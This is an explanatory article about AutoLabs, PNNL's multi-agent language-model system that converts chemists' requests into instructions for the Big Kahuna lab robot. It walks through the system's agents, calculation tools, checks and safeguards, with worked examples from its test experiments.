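# AutoLabs: PNNL's AI agent for turning experimental goals into lab-robot instructions

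## The robot and the problem of programming it

AutoLabs is software that turns a chemist's plain-language description of an experiment into a file that a laboratory robot can run. A team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Richland, Washington, built it on AI models from OpenAI. PNNL announced it on 25 June 2026 in *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*. *Scientific Reports* published the technical paper, *AutoLabs*, by Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, on the same day.

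The user types a request in ordinary English, such as one for a set of battery electrolytes that combine a salt, a solvent and an additive in different amounts. AutoLabs asks about anything unclear, calculates how much of each chemical belongs in each vial, and writes an ordered list of steps. After automatic checks and a review by the user, it converts the list into an XML file, a structured text file that the robot's software loads and executes.

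### What Big Kahuna does

The robot is Big Kahuna, an automated chemistry workstation from Unchained Labs, a company in Pleasanton, California. It is a liquid handler, a machine that measures out liquids, and in this case powders too, into many small containers in one run. Robotic arms work above a deck, and the buyer chooses most of the equipment on both. Unchained Labs offers dispensers for solids and liquids, a gripper that moves vials and whole plates, a balance with a camera, a station that heats, cools and stirs, one that caps and uncaps vials, a vortexing station (which shakes vials to mix their contents) and a heated block for filtering, among other parts. The deck for reaction screening in Unchained Labs' *Big Kahuna Process chemistry* (2018) has all of these except the filter block, and it can dose slurries as well as powders and liquids. The company's *Big Kahuna Small molecule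 preformulation* (2021) advertises another version, for drug developers, that filters 96 solutions while they are still hot so that the drug stays dissolved.

Vials sit in rectangular plates, with letters for the rows and numbers for the columns, so that B3 is the third vial in the second row. The size of the vials fixes how many fit. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLabs*, the preprint that preceded the journal paper, give the sizes in the standing instructions that the AI models read before any request:

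| Vial size | Plate (rows × columns) | Vials per plate | Can the robot cap them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mL or 1.2 mL | 8 × 12 | 96 | No |
| 2 mL | 6 × 8 | 48 | Yes |
| 4 mL or 8 mL | 4 × 6 | 24 | Yes |
| 20 mL | 2 × 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 125 mL | 1 × 2 | 2 | No |

A sample should also fill between 10 and 80 percent of its vial. Heating ranges from 25 to 180 °C, stirring goes up to 700 revolutions per minute, and vortexing goes up to 1,000.

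PNNL lists filtering among the things Big Kahuna can do, but the instructions in the preprint contain no filtering step. They allow AutoLabs to add a chemical, transfer material between plates, cap, uncap, heat, stir, vortex, wait, and run a timer on each vial. So the system, at least in its 2025 form, could write runs for only some of what the robot can do.

PNNL uses Big Kahuna mainly to study battery materials, and much of the laboratory's published work with similar robots concerns redox flow batteries. These batteries store energy in liquid electrolytes, which pumps move from external tanks into a central stack. They are candidates for storing electricity on the grid for long periods. The more active compound an electrolyte can dissolve, the more energy it stores, but it must also conduct well and stay stable. Liang (2026), in *Automation-Enabled High-Throughput Workflows for Redox Flow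 Battery Materials Screening and Validation*, identifies the large number of possible molecules, salts and solvents as one obstacle to progress in the field. The PNNL solubility workflow that Liang describes handles more than 200 samples per round.

An earlier project shows the scale of the problem. In *An integrated high-throughput robotic platform and active learning approach for accelerated discovery*, Noh, Doan and colleagues (2024) looked for the organic solvents that dissolve the most of a single battery compound. They started with 22 solvents, and mixing each pair in nine proportions gave 2,079 more candidates. With Big Kahuna preparing the samples, 42 measurements took about 27 hours, or 39 minutes each, compared with roughly 525 minutes each for a person working through them one at a time. Most of the time saved comes from working in parallel, because every sample must stand for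 eight hours to settle and the robot lets all 42 stand at once.

PNNL puts the general advantage lower, at 5 to 10 times more experiments than would be practical by hand. Both figures compare a robot with a person at the bench, so they don't measure what AutoLabs adds.

### Why setting up a run is slow

The solubility study also shows some of what somebody has to specify before the robot can start. The chemical goal was simply to make saturated solutions of one compound in 40 solvents and measure how much dissolved, but the procedure that Noh and colleagues describe is much more detailed. The robot dispensed powder into 2 mL vials, then added the first solvent, then the second. It capped the vials immediately because organic solvents evaporate. It vortexed them at 1,000 revolutions per minute and stirred them at 500, for one to three hours, and left them at 20 °C for eight hours. Then it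 drew 30 microliters of the clear liquid from each vial, slowly to avoid sucking up undissolved solid, and moved it to a tube for analysis along with 600 microliters of a reference solution. The team entered its experiment designs in Library Studio, a program from Unchained Labs.

Some of those choices depend on the chemistry and others on the machine, and the two conflict. The instructions in the preprint, for instance, call for caps on vials before heating, but the robot cannot cap the vials that fit 96 to a plate. If a chemist asks for 96 heated samples, the robot cannot prepare them unaided in one plate, so the plan has to change, perhaps to two plates of 48. Solids normally go in before liquids, unless the liquid is water-based. Stirring needs a speed, then a waiting time, then another command to set the speed back to zero. A chemist at the bench would do most of this without thinking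 about it or writing it down.

A scientist who knows the experiment and an engineer who knows the instrument each have to learn enough of the other's subject to agree on the steps. PNNL reports that this back-and-forth can take weeks.

The engineer is Heather Job, a systems engineer who operates and programs Big Kahuna, trains other people to use it, and co-wrote the AutoLabs paper. Job says the laboratory is lucky to have software that comes with its robots, but that without a lot of training it can take "a really long time" to turn an idea into the robot's specific operations. The manufacturer, Unchained Labs, says in its brochure that users of its LEA software can design complex experiments quickly. Both claims can be true if "users" means trained users, and Job's complaint is that most chemists are not trained. PNNL gives no log of working hours to support the estimate of "weeks", so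 it is best read as an experienced engineer's description of the job, and it doesn't show whether AutoLabs saves that time.

In an August account of its wider robotics program, PNNL (2026) says that as recently as five years ago, an engineer had to write code for every movement of a robot that handled laboratory equipment, and could need months or years to get a whole system working. Big Kahuna comes with control software, so the robot can already perform actions such as capping a vial. Job's problem is that somebody still has to decide which vials need caps and when.

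### Language models, agents and self-driving laboratories

AutoLabs gives that job to language models, which are AI models that read and write text. PNNL tested it with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer releases have since overtaken. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, while o3-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, which helps with arithmetic and planning.

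An agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and sometimes tools, and that chooses its own next action. A tool is an ordinary program function that the agent can call for a result it might get wrong by itself. For example, one tool in AutoLabs takes the name of a chemical and a number of moles (the chemist's unit for counting molecules) and returns a volume. AutoLabs has several agents, including one supervisor that talks to the user and assigns work to the others.

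PNNL presents the project as a step toward self-driving laboratories. Panapitiya and colleagues describe a full version in which machines would read the literature, propose a hypothesis, design the experiment, run it, monitor it, adjust it and interpret the results. AutoLabs covers a small part of this process. The chemist chooses the experiment, and AutoLabs works out how Big Kahuna should carry it out. AutoLabs does not examine the resulting data.

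PNNL has used other software to choose experiments. In the solvent study, Noh and colleagues trained a statistical model on existing measurements, used it to predict solubility in the untested mixtures, and used an optimization program to pick the next 40 to try. After three rounds, they had measured 218 of the 2,101 candidates and found 18 new mixtures above their solubility target. In later work with the University of Washington, summarized in PNNL (2025), optimization software varied the concentrations, time and temperature of a reaction and found 11 sets of conditions with yields above 90 percent, also in three rounds. These programs choose which mixtures or conditions to test within a kind of experiment that people have already set up. AutoLabs is meant to help with the setup, so a laboratory could in principle use both.

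Translating a chemist's request also involves some choices, though, because chemists leave things out. In the preprint by Panapitiya and colleagues, the agents have instructions to fill many of the gaps from their own chemical knowledge, including the size of the vials, the order of additions, when and how long to stir, and whether to heat. They also have instructions to ask when something is unclear. Even a minor choice, such as a stirring speed that nobody specified, is a decision about the experiment, and the chemist may not notice that AutoLabs has made it.

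The team wants to extend AutoLabs. In June, PNNL mentioned adding literature reviews and a memory that would let the system learn over time. A month later, Gihan Panapitiya, the data scientist who leads the project, told the trade magazine *R&D World* that the team was also working on hypothesis generation and continuous self-improvement, as Rock-Torcivia reports in *Inside AutoLabs* (2026). The published tests do not cover these planned features.

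### Who built it, and when

Four people at PNNL wrote the paper. Panapitiya had the idea, led the project and worked on the agents' design. Emily Saldanha managed the project and helped build the agents and the evaluation methods. Olivia Hess worked on what the agents can do. Job supplied the knowledge of Big Kahuna and designed the test experiments. All four also acted as test users, Job as the expert and the others as non-experts, according to the preprint's contribution statement.

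AutoLabs began as a single agent. Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia that the language model tended to lose track of its original instructions in long conversations, so the team split the work among several agents.

PNNL funded AutoLabs through an internal investment in generative AI. The investment is part of its Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, which national laboratories use to fund research they choose themselves. Two PNNL research centers, the Center for AI and the Center for Continuum Computing, gave further support. On its project page, PNNL describes the aim as efficiently translating experiment requirements into specifications for robotic hardware.

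The preprint appeared on 30 September 2025 with a link to the code on GitHub. The journal version, published nine months later, makes narrower claims. Panapitiya and colleagues wrote in the preprint that AutoLabs "achieves near-expert procedural accuracy" on difficult syntheses. In the journal, they wrote that it "approaches expert-authored reference procedures on the benchmark", a claim limited to five test experiments and the answers the team wrote for them.

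The preprint presented AutoLabs as useful well beyond Big Kahuna. The journal paper claims only that the design could be adapted to other liquid handlers, with changes to the instructions and the output format, and says the evaluation should be treated as a case study of one system. The news release issued the same day as the journal paper kept the broader claim, quoting Panapitiya as saying that the design capabilities "extend beyond this one robot". All the tests in the paper used Big Kahuna's constraints and file format.

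## How AutoLabs turns a request into a robot file

The simplest of PNNL's five test experiments is to prepare eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol. Naphthalene is a white solid once common in mothballs, and methanol is a liquid that dissolves it. Chemists calibrate an analytical instrument with samples of known concentration before using it to measure unknown ones.

The request specifies 10 mL samples, each with 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 or 50 mg of naphthalene and methanol making up the rest. The samples are to be capped, vortexed for ten minutes and not heated. The request leaves out the vial size and positions, the volume of methanol in each vial, the order in which to add the chemicals and the vortexing speed, so AutoLabs has to work these out or ask.

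Panapitiya and colleagues published the full instructions that the supervisor starts from, along with the reference procedure, which is the human expert's answer to the same request. Together, these documents show what has to happen at each stage, though the preprint has no transcript of the conversation about these samples.

### The supervisor's instructions

The supervisor is the only agent that communicates directly with the user. It starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about four pages long. The prompt describes the robot, the format of each step, some rules of laboratory practice and the job of each sub-agent. It ends with an instruction to write formulas in a form that Streamlit, a tool for building web pages in Python, can display, so the conversation presumably takes place in a browser.

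A list near the top of the prompt matches vial sizes to four plates, in lines such as "2x4 array = 20 mL vials", and the prompt limits the model to those plates. A later passage lists seven vial sizes, including a 125 mL vial in a 1 × 2 plate that is missing from the first list. In ordinary software, a programmer would have to decide which list applies, but a language model can follow either one, and the user may never learn which it used.

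The contradiction doesn't affect the choice of vial here. Ten milliliters would overflow an 8 mL vial and fill only 8 percent of a 125 mL vial, below the 10 percent minimum, but it fills half of a 20 mL vial. The eight samples fill one plate of 20 mL vials, from A1 to B4.

The prompt also requires the agents to write every robot step using one of three words, Add, Set or Transfer. A Set step must name its action exactly as the prompt spells it ("HeatingTemp", for example, not "Heating").

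| Step | What the robot does | Value written for each vial |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Dispenses a chemical | Milligrams of a solid or microliters of a liquid |
| Transfer | Moves liquid, or a whole vial, to another plate | Destination and amount |
| Set Cap, Set Uncap | Puts a cap on or takes it off | 1 for on, 0 for off |
| Set HeatingTemp | Brings the vials to a temperature | Degrees Celsius |
| Set StirRate, Set VortexRate | Starts or stops mixing | Revolutions per minute, with 0 to stop |
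| Set Delay | Waits | Minutes |
| Set VialTimers | Times each vial separately | Minutes |

The prompt limits the vortexing speed to 1,000 revolutions per minute but sets no default, so AutoLabs could either ask the user for a speed or choose one itself. The expert's procedure uses 500 revolutions per minute. The prompt requires the model to have the user confirm that its reasoning is correct before it writes the final list.

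Some of the instructions closely resemble the test experiments. One explains, in nearly the same words as the battery electrolyte test, how to calculate with a "modifier" that the robot dispenses as a dilute solution in a solvent. Another goes through the timed transfers that the hardest test needs. These rules may well come from Job's ordinary work with the robot, but they gave AutoLabs specific help with those two problems that it would not have with an unfamiliar request.

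### The five sub-agents

When the request arrives, the supervisor decides which of five sub-agents should handle it next. In its June announcement, PNNL compares this setup to a program that books a vacation, with separate agents for plane tickets, hotels and the weather. The team built the setup with LangGraph, a software framework that treats each agent as a point on a chart and uses the connections between points to determine what can run next. The work can therefore branch or return to an earlier agent.

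The sub-agent that understands and refines the request comes first in the prompt's suggested order. It checks with the user that it has understood the experiment and the source chemicals. For the calibration samples, it might ask whether the naphthalene is a powder or a ready-made solution, because the request doesn't make that clear.

The chemical calculations agent then works out the amounts. The vial arrangement agent assigns each mixture to a position and tries to keep the number of addition steps low. Here that means adding naphthalene to all eight vials in one step and then methanol in another.

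Next, the processing steps agent adds the steps other than dispensing. The user asked for caps and vortexing, so the agent must add a capping step, a vortexing speed, a ten-minute wait and a command to stop. The final steps agent gathers everything into one list in the required format.

The models do not always follow this sequence. Panapitiya and colleagues found that an agent could produce the final list at almost any stage, because the instructions for writing it are in a system prompt shared by the agents. They therefore programmed AutoLabs to stop generating as soon as a complete list appears. In the tests where every agent ran on o3-mini, the reasoning model, the final steps agent ran only once, because the other agents had nearly always finished the list first.

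The team split the work among agents to keep the model from losing track of its instructions in long conversations. Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia that each sub-agent starts every task from its own set of instructions, so a long exchange with the user doesn't come between the instructions and the task. This is a sensible remedy, but the common system prompt weakens it because the agents evidently share some instructions that only one of them needs. The supervisor also still has to manage the whole conversation. The journal paper gives the same problem of lost instructions as the reason for also checking the list after the agents write it.

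PNNL also tested a single-agent version. It has the same calculation tools and checks, and its prompt differs mainly in leaving out the descriptions of the other agents.

### Calculating the amounts

For the calibration samples, the main calculation is how much methanol to add. The naphthalene takes up some of the 10 mL, so the expert's procedure works out its volume from its mass and density and subtracts that from the total. For the vial with 5 mg:

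$$V_{\text{naphthalene}} = \frac{0.005\ \text{g}}{1.14\ \text{g/mL}} = 0.00439\ \text{mL}$$

$$V_{\text{methanol}} = 10 - 0.00439 = 9.99561\ \text{mL}$$

The vial with 50 mg needs 9.95614 mL of methanol by the same method. The calculation assumes that naphthalene has the same volume dissolved as it does solid, which is close enough here because the whole correction is less than half a percent.

For calculations like this one, the team gave the chemical calculations agent four Python tools. In the table, ρ is a chemical's density in grams per milliliter and M is its molecular weight, the mass of one mole in grams. Concentrations are in moles per liter, also abbreviated M.

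| Tool | What the agent supplies | What the tool calculates |
|---|---|---|
| get_chem_volume | Name and mass m | Volume = m / ρ |
| find_the_volume_corresponding_to_moles | Name and number of moles n | Volume = n × M / ρ |
| find_the_concentration_of_n_percent_solution | Name, including the percentage p | Concentration = 1,000 × ρ × (p / 100) / M |
| find_chemical_amounts_in_a_solution | Two names, their total concentration C, their molar ratio R and the volume of solution L in liters | Volumes = [C / (R + 1)] × L × M₁ / ρ₁ and [R × C / (R + 1)] × L × M₂ / ρ₂ |

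The get_chem_volume tool can do the division for naphthalene, but none of the four tools does the subtraction that follows, so the model has to do it itself. The prompt contains a reminder to allow for the volume of everything else in the vial.

The other tools are for the harder tests. One test requires 0.5 millimoles of benzaldehyde in each vial. Benzaldehyde weighs 106.12 grams per mole and has a density of 1.045 g/mL, so each vial needs 53.06 mg, or 50.8 microliters. Another test combines acetic acid and methanol at a total concentration of 4 M in 2 mL, with half as many moles of methanol as acid. The last tool in the table calculates concentrations of 2.67 M for the acid and 1.33 M for the methanol, then converts these to about 305 and 108 microliters.

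The percentage tool's calculation doesn't match its description. The test with benzaldehyde also uses a 28 percent solution of ammonia in water, with a density of 0.896 grams per milliliter. A liter weighs 896 grams and contains 250.88 grams of ammonia. Dividing that by ammonia's molecular weight of 17.031 gives 14.73 M, so the robot must add about 204 microliters to get 3 M of ammonia in 1 mL. The calculation is right if 28 percent means 28 grams of ammonia in every 100 grams of solution, which is how suppliers normally label it. But Panapitiya and colleagues describe the tool as one for percentages by weight per volume, meaning grams per 100 milliliters. For a solution labeled that way, the tool should not use the density, and the correct answer would be 16.44 M.

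The tool also uses a language model to find the percentage in the name the agent supplies. When an agent supplied "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" during the tests, the tool calculated with the wrong concentration.

### Where the chemical data come from

The formulas are ordinary code, but they need a density and usually a molecular weight. The journal paper gives two accounts of where those numbers come from. In the Results section, Panapitiya and colleagues write that the tools look up molecular weights in a curated database drawn from PubChem, the US National Institutes of Health's public collection of chemical data, rather than relying only on a language model's built-in knowledge. In the Methods section, they write that three of the four tools get molecular weights by calling a language model. The fourth, get_chem_volume, needs only a density, which also comes from a language model.

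In the preprint, Panapitiya and colleagues described the tools in almost the same words, including the language-model calls, but without the sentence about PubChem, so that claim is new in the journal version. The supplement includes several calculations that use specific molecular weights and densities, with no source for them. The team may have added a database between the two versions and left the old Methods text unchanged, or the Results section may overstate what the tools do. The two papers don't settle the question, but the code that ran the tests would.

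Even if the Results section is right, the database covers only molecular weights. Densities still come from a language model, and all four tools use them.

A wrong density for naphthalene hardly matters. If the model's figure were 1.0 instead of 1.14, the methanol in the fullest vial would change by about 6 microliters in 10 mL. The error matters much more for a liquid that the robot measures by volume. If the model's figure for benzaldehyde were 10 percent too low, every vial would get 11 percent too much of it. A language model's figures are probably reliable for common chemicals such as methanol and benzaldehyde, but they are less likely to be reliable for the unusual compounds that battery researchers want to screen.

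### The list of steps

The result of all this work is a list in a strict format. Each line names an action and a plate, followed by a value for every vial in curly brackets. In that format, the expert's six steps for the calibration samples look like this:

```
Add naphthalene (mg) to vials in Plate 1.
  {A1: 5, A2: 10, A3: 15, A4: 20, B1: 25, B2: 30, B3: 35, B4: 50}
Add methanol (uL) to vials in Plate 1.
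  {A1: 9995.61, A2: 9991.23, A3: 9986.84, A4: 9982.46,
   B1: 9978.07, B2: 9973.68, B3: 9969.30, B4: 9956.14}
Set Cap vials in Plate 1.
  {A1: 1, A2: 1, A3: 1, A4: 1, B1: 1, B2: 1, B3: 1, B4: 1}
Set VortexRate to 500 rpm in Plate 1.
  {A1: 500, A2: 500, A3: 500, A4: 500, B1: 500, B2: 500, B3: 500, B4: 500}
Set Delay to 10 min in Plate 1.
  {A1: 10, A2: 10, A3: 10, A4: 10, B1: 10, B2: 10, B3: 10, B4: 10}
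Set VortexRate to 0 rpm in Plate 1.
  {A1: 0, A2: 0, A3: 0, A4: 0, B1: 0, B2: 0, B3: 0, B4: 0}
```

AutoLabs' actual output also has a pair of tags around each step and another pair around the whole list. The naphthalene goes in first because it is a solid and methanol contains no water. The final line, which is easy to forget, is the command that stops the vortexing.

Much of the format exists so that ordinary code can later read the list. For instance, the prompt forbids the model to shorten a list of vials with an ellipsis, because a program could not tell which vials were left out. It also forbids units inside the curly brackets in Add and Set steps.

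In a transfer step, each entry pairs a vial in one plate with a vial in another and gives the amount with its unit. For example, {A1: [A1, 100uL]} moves 100 microliters from A1 in one plate to A1 in the other. The model also has to label the step "uniform" if the amount is the same for every vial and "discrete" if the amounts differ.

The same kind of step can move whole vials, which is useful for studying how a reaction progresses over time. The robot carries the vials to a heated plate, starts a timer for each, and removes each one when its time is up. The word MoveVial and a timer label in round brackets distinguish a vial move from a liquid transfer.

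The prompt contradicts itself again here. One example places the timer step between the two transfers, but a later passage requires it before both. The examples also list 5 microliters for each vial, although the robot is moving the whole vial. Anyone improving AutoLabs on timed experiments could start by fixing these instructions.

### Guided and unguided checks

AutoLabs can check the final list in one of two ways before the user sees it. One way is to run seven guided checks in sequence, each looking for one kind of error. The team wrote these checks based on mistakes that the models often made.

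| Guided check | What it examines | In the calibration run |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Whether each chemical goes in with as few steps as possible | One step each for naphthalene and methanol |
| Units | Milligrams for solids, microliters for liquids | Milligrams of naphthalene, microliters of methanol |
| Delays | Enough time for heating, stirring or vortexing | Ten minutes between starting and stopping |
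| Plates | Whether the plate and positions suit the vials | A 2 × 4 plate for 20 mL vials |
| Solvents | The choice and volume of solvent | Enough methanol to reach 10 mL |
| Transfers | Clear sources and destinations | No transfers to examine |
| Additions | The structure of each addition and its dispensing label | A powder label for naphthalene, a liquid one for methanol |

Each of the seven checks is a function that sends the steps to a language model with a question about one topic, such as whether they use the right plate, rather than code that tests them against fixed rules. The model can miss an error or change something that was already right. The descriptions of the checks also leave out some of the robot's requirements, including caps before heating and the limits on temperature and mixing speed.

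An unguided check reviews the whole procedure at once. It uses OpenAI's o3-mini, even in versions of AutoLabs whose other agents run on GPT-4o. The model receives the system prompt, the entire conversation with the user and the list of steps. It returns a true-or-false value for whether the steps need correction ("Modify"), an explanation of what is wrong ("Reasoning") and a revised list ("Corrected Steps").

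Suppose the draft for the calibration samples left out the command to stop vortexing. A review that caught the error would return a Modify value of true, an explanation that the vortexing never ends, and a new list with the missing command added. AutoLabs would then submit the new list for another review. If that review returned false, AutoLabs would keep the list and stop checking. It allows up to five rounds of review.

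The name "unguided" is a little misleading, because the reviewing model also gets a list of common errors. Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia that the self-check uses a checklist and repeated rounds that continue until the system is confident that no errors remain. The model judges this itself, without comparing the steps with a correct answer or trying them on the robot, so a mistaken assumption about the chemistry could survive all five rounds. In the automated tests, the two kinds of check helped with different errors, and the unguided one sometimes added needless steps.

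### Choosing how to dispense

The user then chooses options for each step, mostly about how the robot should dispense the chemicals. A language model suggests options, using guidance from engineers who know the instrument. For a solid, the basic label is Powder. A liquid needs either SyringePump or PDT. The team recommends SyringePump for water and liquids that mix with it, and PDT for liquids that don't. PDT also requires a tip size, such as 1,000 microliters or 10 mL.

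Naphthalene would therefore get the Powder label. Methanol mixes freely with water, so SyringePump is the natural choice. The user could add 4Tip to dispense through several tips at once, or Hover to keep the tip above the liquid. Other options control what happens to leftover solvent, track each liquid's source and destination, or alert an operator when the robot needs attention.

A chemist who has never used Big Kahuna may have little basis for these choices. The suggestions help, but this is one point where the user still has to deal with the details of the machine. The choices are the last input AutoLabs needs from the user before it creates the robot's XML file, which the team calls the hardware file.

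### From the list to the hardware file

The central design decision in AutoLabs is to have language models write a short list of steps and a conventional program with fixed rules translate that list into the XML hardware file.

Panapitiya and colleagues give two reasons for using fixed rules instead of a language model to write the file. First, they argue that a model can still get such a file wrong after several revisions, citing CLAIRify, an earlier system in which a language model fills in a template and then revises it. Second, a model would cost more because Big Kahuna's files are long and AI companies charge for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Fixed rules avoid both problems because the files have a regular structure, which the team worked out by hand from the files of earlier experiments.

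The list is also much easier to review. A chemist can read the six steps for the calibration samples and notice a missing cap or an odd amount, which few chemists could do with an XML file.

Each file has three parts: the chemicals, the instrument settings, and the steps. For the calibration samples, the program would enter naphthalene and methanol under chemicals, the relevant parameters under settings, and both additions, the capping, and the timed vortexing under steps.

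AutoLabs still uses a language model at this stage to pick out the names of the chemicals and parameters from the list and to count the plates. A model also supplies facts that the list may not contain, including each chemical's state (solid or liquid), molecular weight and density. The team reports that fixed rules can generate the files "with perfect accuracy", but that accuracy can only apply to the translation itself. If a model describes a solid as a liquid, or the list gives a wrong amount, the program will copy the error into the file.

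The density in the file may differ from the one the calculations agent used earlier. The paper describes separate language-model calls for the calculations and the file and mentions no link between them, so they could return different values for the same chemical. Storing each value once would remove that risk, and showing it to the user would let a chemist correct it.

The finished file goes into the robot's own software. Unchained Labs (2021) added an application programming interface, which lets other programs connect directly, in version 10 of its LEA software for Big Kahuna, but the AutoLabs paper describes importing files instead. Importing a file leaves a pause between writing an experiment and running it.

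### The six safeguards

In the journal paper, Panapitiya and colleagues list six safeguards that are meant to keep AutoLabs reliable in a laboratory:

1. self-checks that review and refine the steps
2. Python functions for the chemical calculations
3. questions to the user about unclear details, such as purity or concentration
4. validation of all outputs against the limits of the hardware
5. a chance for the user to review, correct and approve the steps before a run
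6. logs that let the team trace unexpected behavior afterwards

The preprint had most of these features but no such list. The list makes the protection sound firmer than it is, most clearly for validation against hardware limits. Later in the same paper, the team explains that AutoLabs relies on plain-language instructions to stay within those limits and does not use "formal schemas or programmatic validation mechanisms". A schema is a set of rules that a program can use to reject an invalid file. The team acknowledges that without one, nothing guarantees that the steps comply, especially after a long conversation, with an ambiguous request or in an unusual case.

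The team prefers plain instructions because they are flexible and quick to change during development. That argument is reasonable for the parts of the prompt that require chemical judgment, such as whether a solvent is volatile enough to need a cap, but weaker for the numerical limits. A few lines of code, run alongside the language models, could reject every stirring rate above 700 revolutions per minute, every temperature above 180 °C and every vial more than 80 percent full.

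The translation program depends on the list having a particular format, and Big Kahuna's software has to accept the file, so the two programs can catch some errors. But a correctly formatted file can still contain the wrong chemistry. For example, both programs would accept half the usual amount of methanol.

Some of the other safeguards work only if a language model uses them. An agent has to call a calculation tool for it to run, and agents running on o3-mini rarely did so in the tests. An agent also has to identify a detail as unclear before it can ask about it, while the same prompt encourages it to fill gaps itself. The logs help users find out what went wrong, but they cannot stop a bad run.

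That leaves much to the user's review, which the team calls a critical step. For the calibration samples, a chemist could check the six steps and sixteen amounts in a few minutes. The reference procedure for one of the harder tests has 21 steps over two plates, with 24 different mixtures on the first plate. When Job reviewed AutoLabs' work on that test, she missed mistakes in the caps and stirring rates.

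## The five test experiments and how answers were scored

PNNL needed to count AutoLabs' mistakes without relying on a person to notice them. Job designed five experiments, the team wrote a correct procedure for each by hand, and a program compared AutoLabs' answers with these procedures.

| Experiment | PNNL's difficulty rating | Steps in the reference | Vials | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
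| 1. Calibration samples | Low | 6 | 8 | Very little |
| 2. Battery electrolytes | Low to medium | 11 | 24 | An additive that comes already diluted |
| 3. Imine synthesis | Medium | 17 | 48 | Eleven liquids and three strengths of ammonia |
| 4. Ester synthesis | High | 21 | 24, plus 24 for analysis | Changing ratios at a fixed total, and a second plate |
| 5. Timed ester synthesis | High | 15 | 24 | Six different heating times on one plate |

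The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty. Experiment 5 has fewer steps than Experiment 4, but Panapitiya and colleagues call it the most complicated type of experiment Big Kahuna does.

### Preparing solutions (Experiments 1 and 2)

Experiment 1 is the set of eight naphthalene samples, where the only real calculation is how much methanol to add.

Experiment 2 is closer to PNNL's battery work. The chemist wants 24 electrolytes, each with a lithium salt, propylene carbonate as the solvent and ethylene carbonate as an additive. Two of the salts go into six vials each, at 20 mg per vial. The third goes into twelve vials, six with 20 mg and six with 50 mg. Within each group of six, the concentration of ethylene carbonate rises from 0 to 1 percent in steps of 0.2. Every vial should end up with 500 microliters. The robot then heats the vials to 40 °C for 30 minutes while stirring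 them.

The difficulty is that the robot dispenses the ethylene carbonate as a stock solution, which is only 1 percent ethylene carbonate and 99 percent propylene carbonate. For a final concentration of *c* percent, the volume of stock is:

$$V_{\text{stock}} = \frac{c}{1\%} \times 500\ \mu\text{L}$$

A vial at 0.2 percent therefore needs 100 microliters of stock and 400 microliters of plain propylene carbonate. A model that overlooks the dilution will calculate 0.2 percent of 500 microliters, which is 1 microliter. If the robot adds 1 microliter of stock, the vial gets a hundredth of the intended additive. This mistake is easy to spot in the 1 percent vials, which should contain stock and salt but no plain propylene carbonate.

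The reference procedure adds 500 microliters of liquid to every vial, whether it holds 20 mg of salt or 50 mg, so it doesn't account for the volume of the salt. The reference for Experiment 1 does account for the volume of the solid, and the system prompt requires AutoLabs to do so.

### Filling a plate with 48 reactions (Experiment 3)

An imine is a compound with a double bond between carbon and nitrogen. In Experiment 3, ammonia dissolved in water supplies the nitrogen and also serves as the solvent. Each vial gets 0.5 millimoles of benzaldehyde and 0.75 millimoles of one of eight other compounds, such as 1-bromobutane. The chemist wants to try each combination twice at each of three ammonia concentrations. This takes 48 vials (8 × 3 × 2), which fill a 6 × 8 plate of 2 mL vials.

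The ammonia comes as a 28 percent solution, which works out at 14.73 M. The volume needed for a concentration *C* in 1 mL is:

$$V_{\text{ammonia}} = \frac{C}{14.73\ \text{M}} \times 1{,}000\ \mu\text{L}$$

Water makes up whatever volume is left. For the vials with 1-bromobutane, Panapitiya and colleagues give these amounts in the supplement, rounded here to the nearest microliter:

| Target ammonia | 28% ammonia (µL) | Benzaldehyde (µL) | 1-bromobutane (µL) | Water (µL) |
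|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 M | 204 | 51 | 81 | 664 |
| 9 M | 611 | 51 | 81 | 257 |
| 12 M | 815 | 51 | 81 | 53 |

The ingredients for the 12 M vials barely fit in 1 mL. If the ammonia solution were weaker than about 13.8 M, they would no longer fit, and a model would have to either report that the request is impossible or exceed the volume without warning. The solution could become too weak because ammonia gas escapes from an opened bottle.

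The 17 reference steps are eleven additions followed by capping, stirring at 700 revolutions per minute, heating to 60 °C, waiting 480 minutes, cooling to 25 °C and stopping the stirrer. Of the last six steps, the request mentions only the heating and an "overnight" wait. AutoLabs has to work out the other four from its instructions or its knowledge of chemistry, and it has to choose a specific duration for the wait.

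### Adding a second plate (Experiment 4)

An acid and an alcohol can react to form an ester and water. Experiment 4 pairs acetic acid with four alcohols (methanol, ethanol, propanol and glycerol), and propanoic and benzoic acid each with methanol and ethanol only. The chemist wants each of these eight pairs at three ratios of alcohol to acid (0.5, 1 and 2), for a total of 24 mixtures of 2 mL each.

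The concentrations of acid and alcohol must add up to 4 M, so changing the ratio changes both amounts. At a ratio of *R*, the acid is at 4 / (*R* + 1) M and the alcohol makes up the rest.

A small amount of sulfuric acid speeds up the reaction. It should be at 0.025 M and comes as a 0.5 M stock solution, so each vial needs 0.025 × 2 / 0.5 = 0.1 mL of stock. For acetic acid and methanol, the amounts are:

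| Ratio | Acid (M) | Alcohol (M) | Acetic acid (µL) | Methanol (µL) | Catalyst stock (µL) | Water (µL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 305 | 108 | 100 | 1,487 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 229 | 162 | 100 | 1,509 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 153 | 216 | 100 | 1,531 |

The robot heats the vials to 80 °C for 30 minutes and cools them to 25 °C. It then dilutes a sample from each vial tenfold for high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which separates and measures the compounds in a liquid. To do this, it combines 100 microliters of the reaction mixture with 900 microliters of water in a second plate and vortexes the plate for 20 minutes. AutoLabs therefore has to keep track of two plates and specify caps and mixing separately for each.

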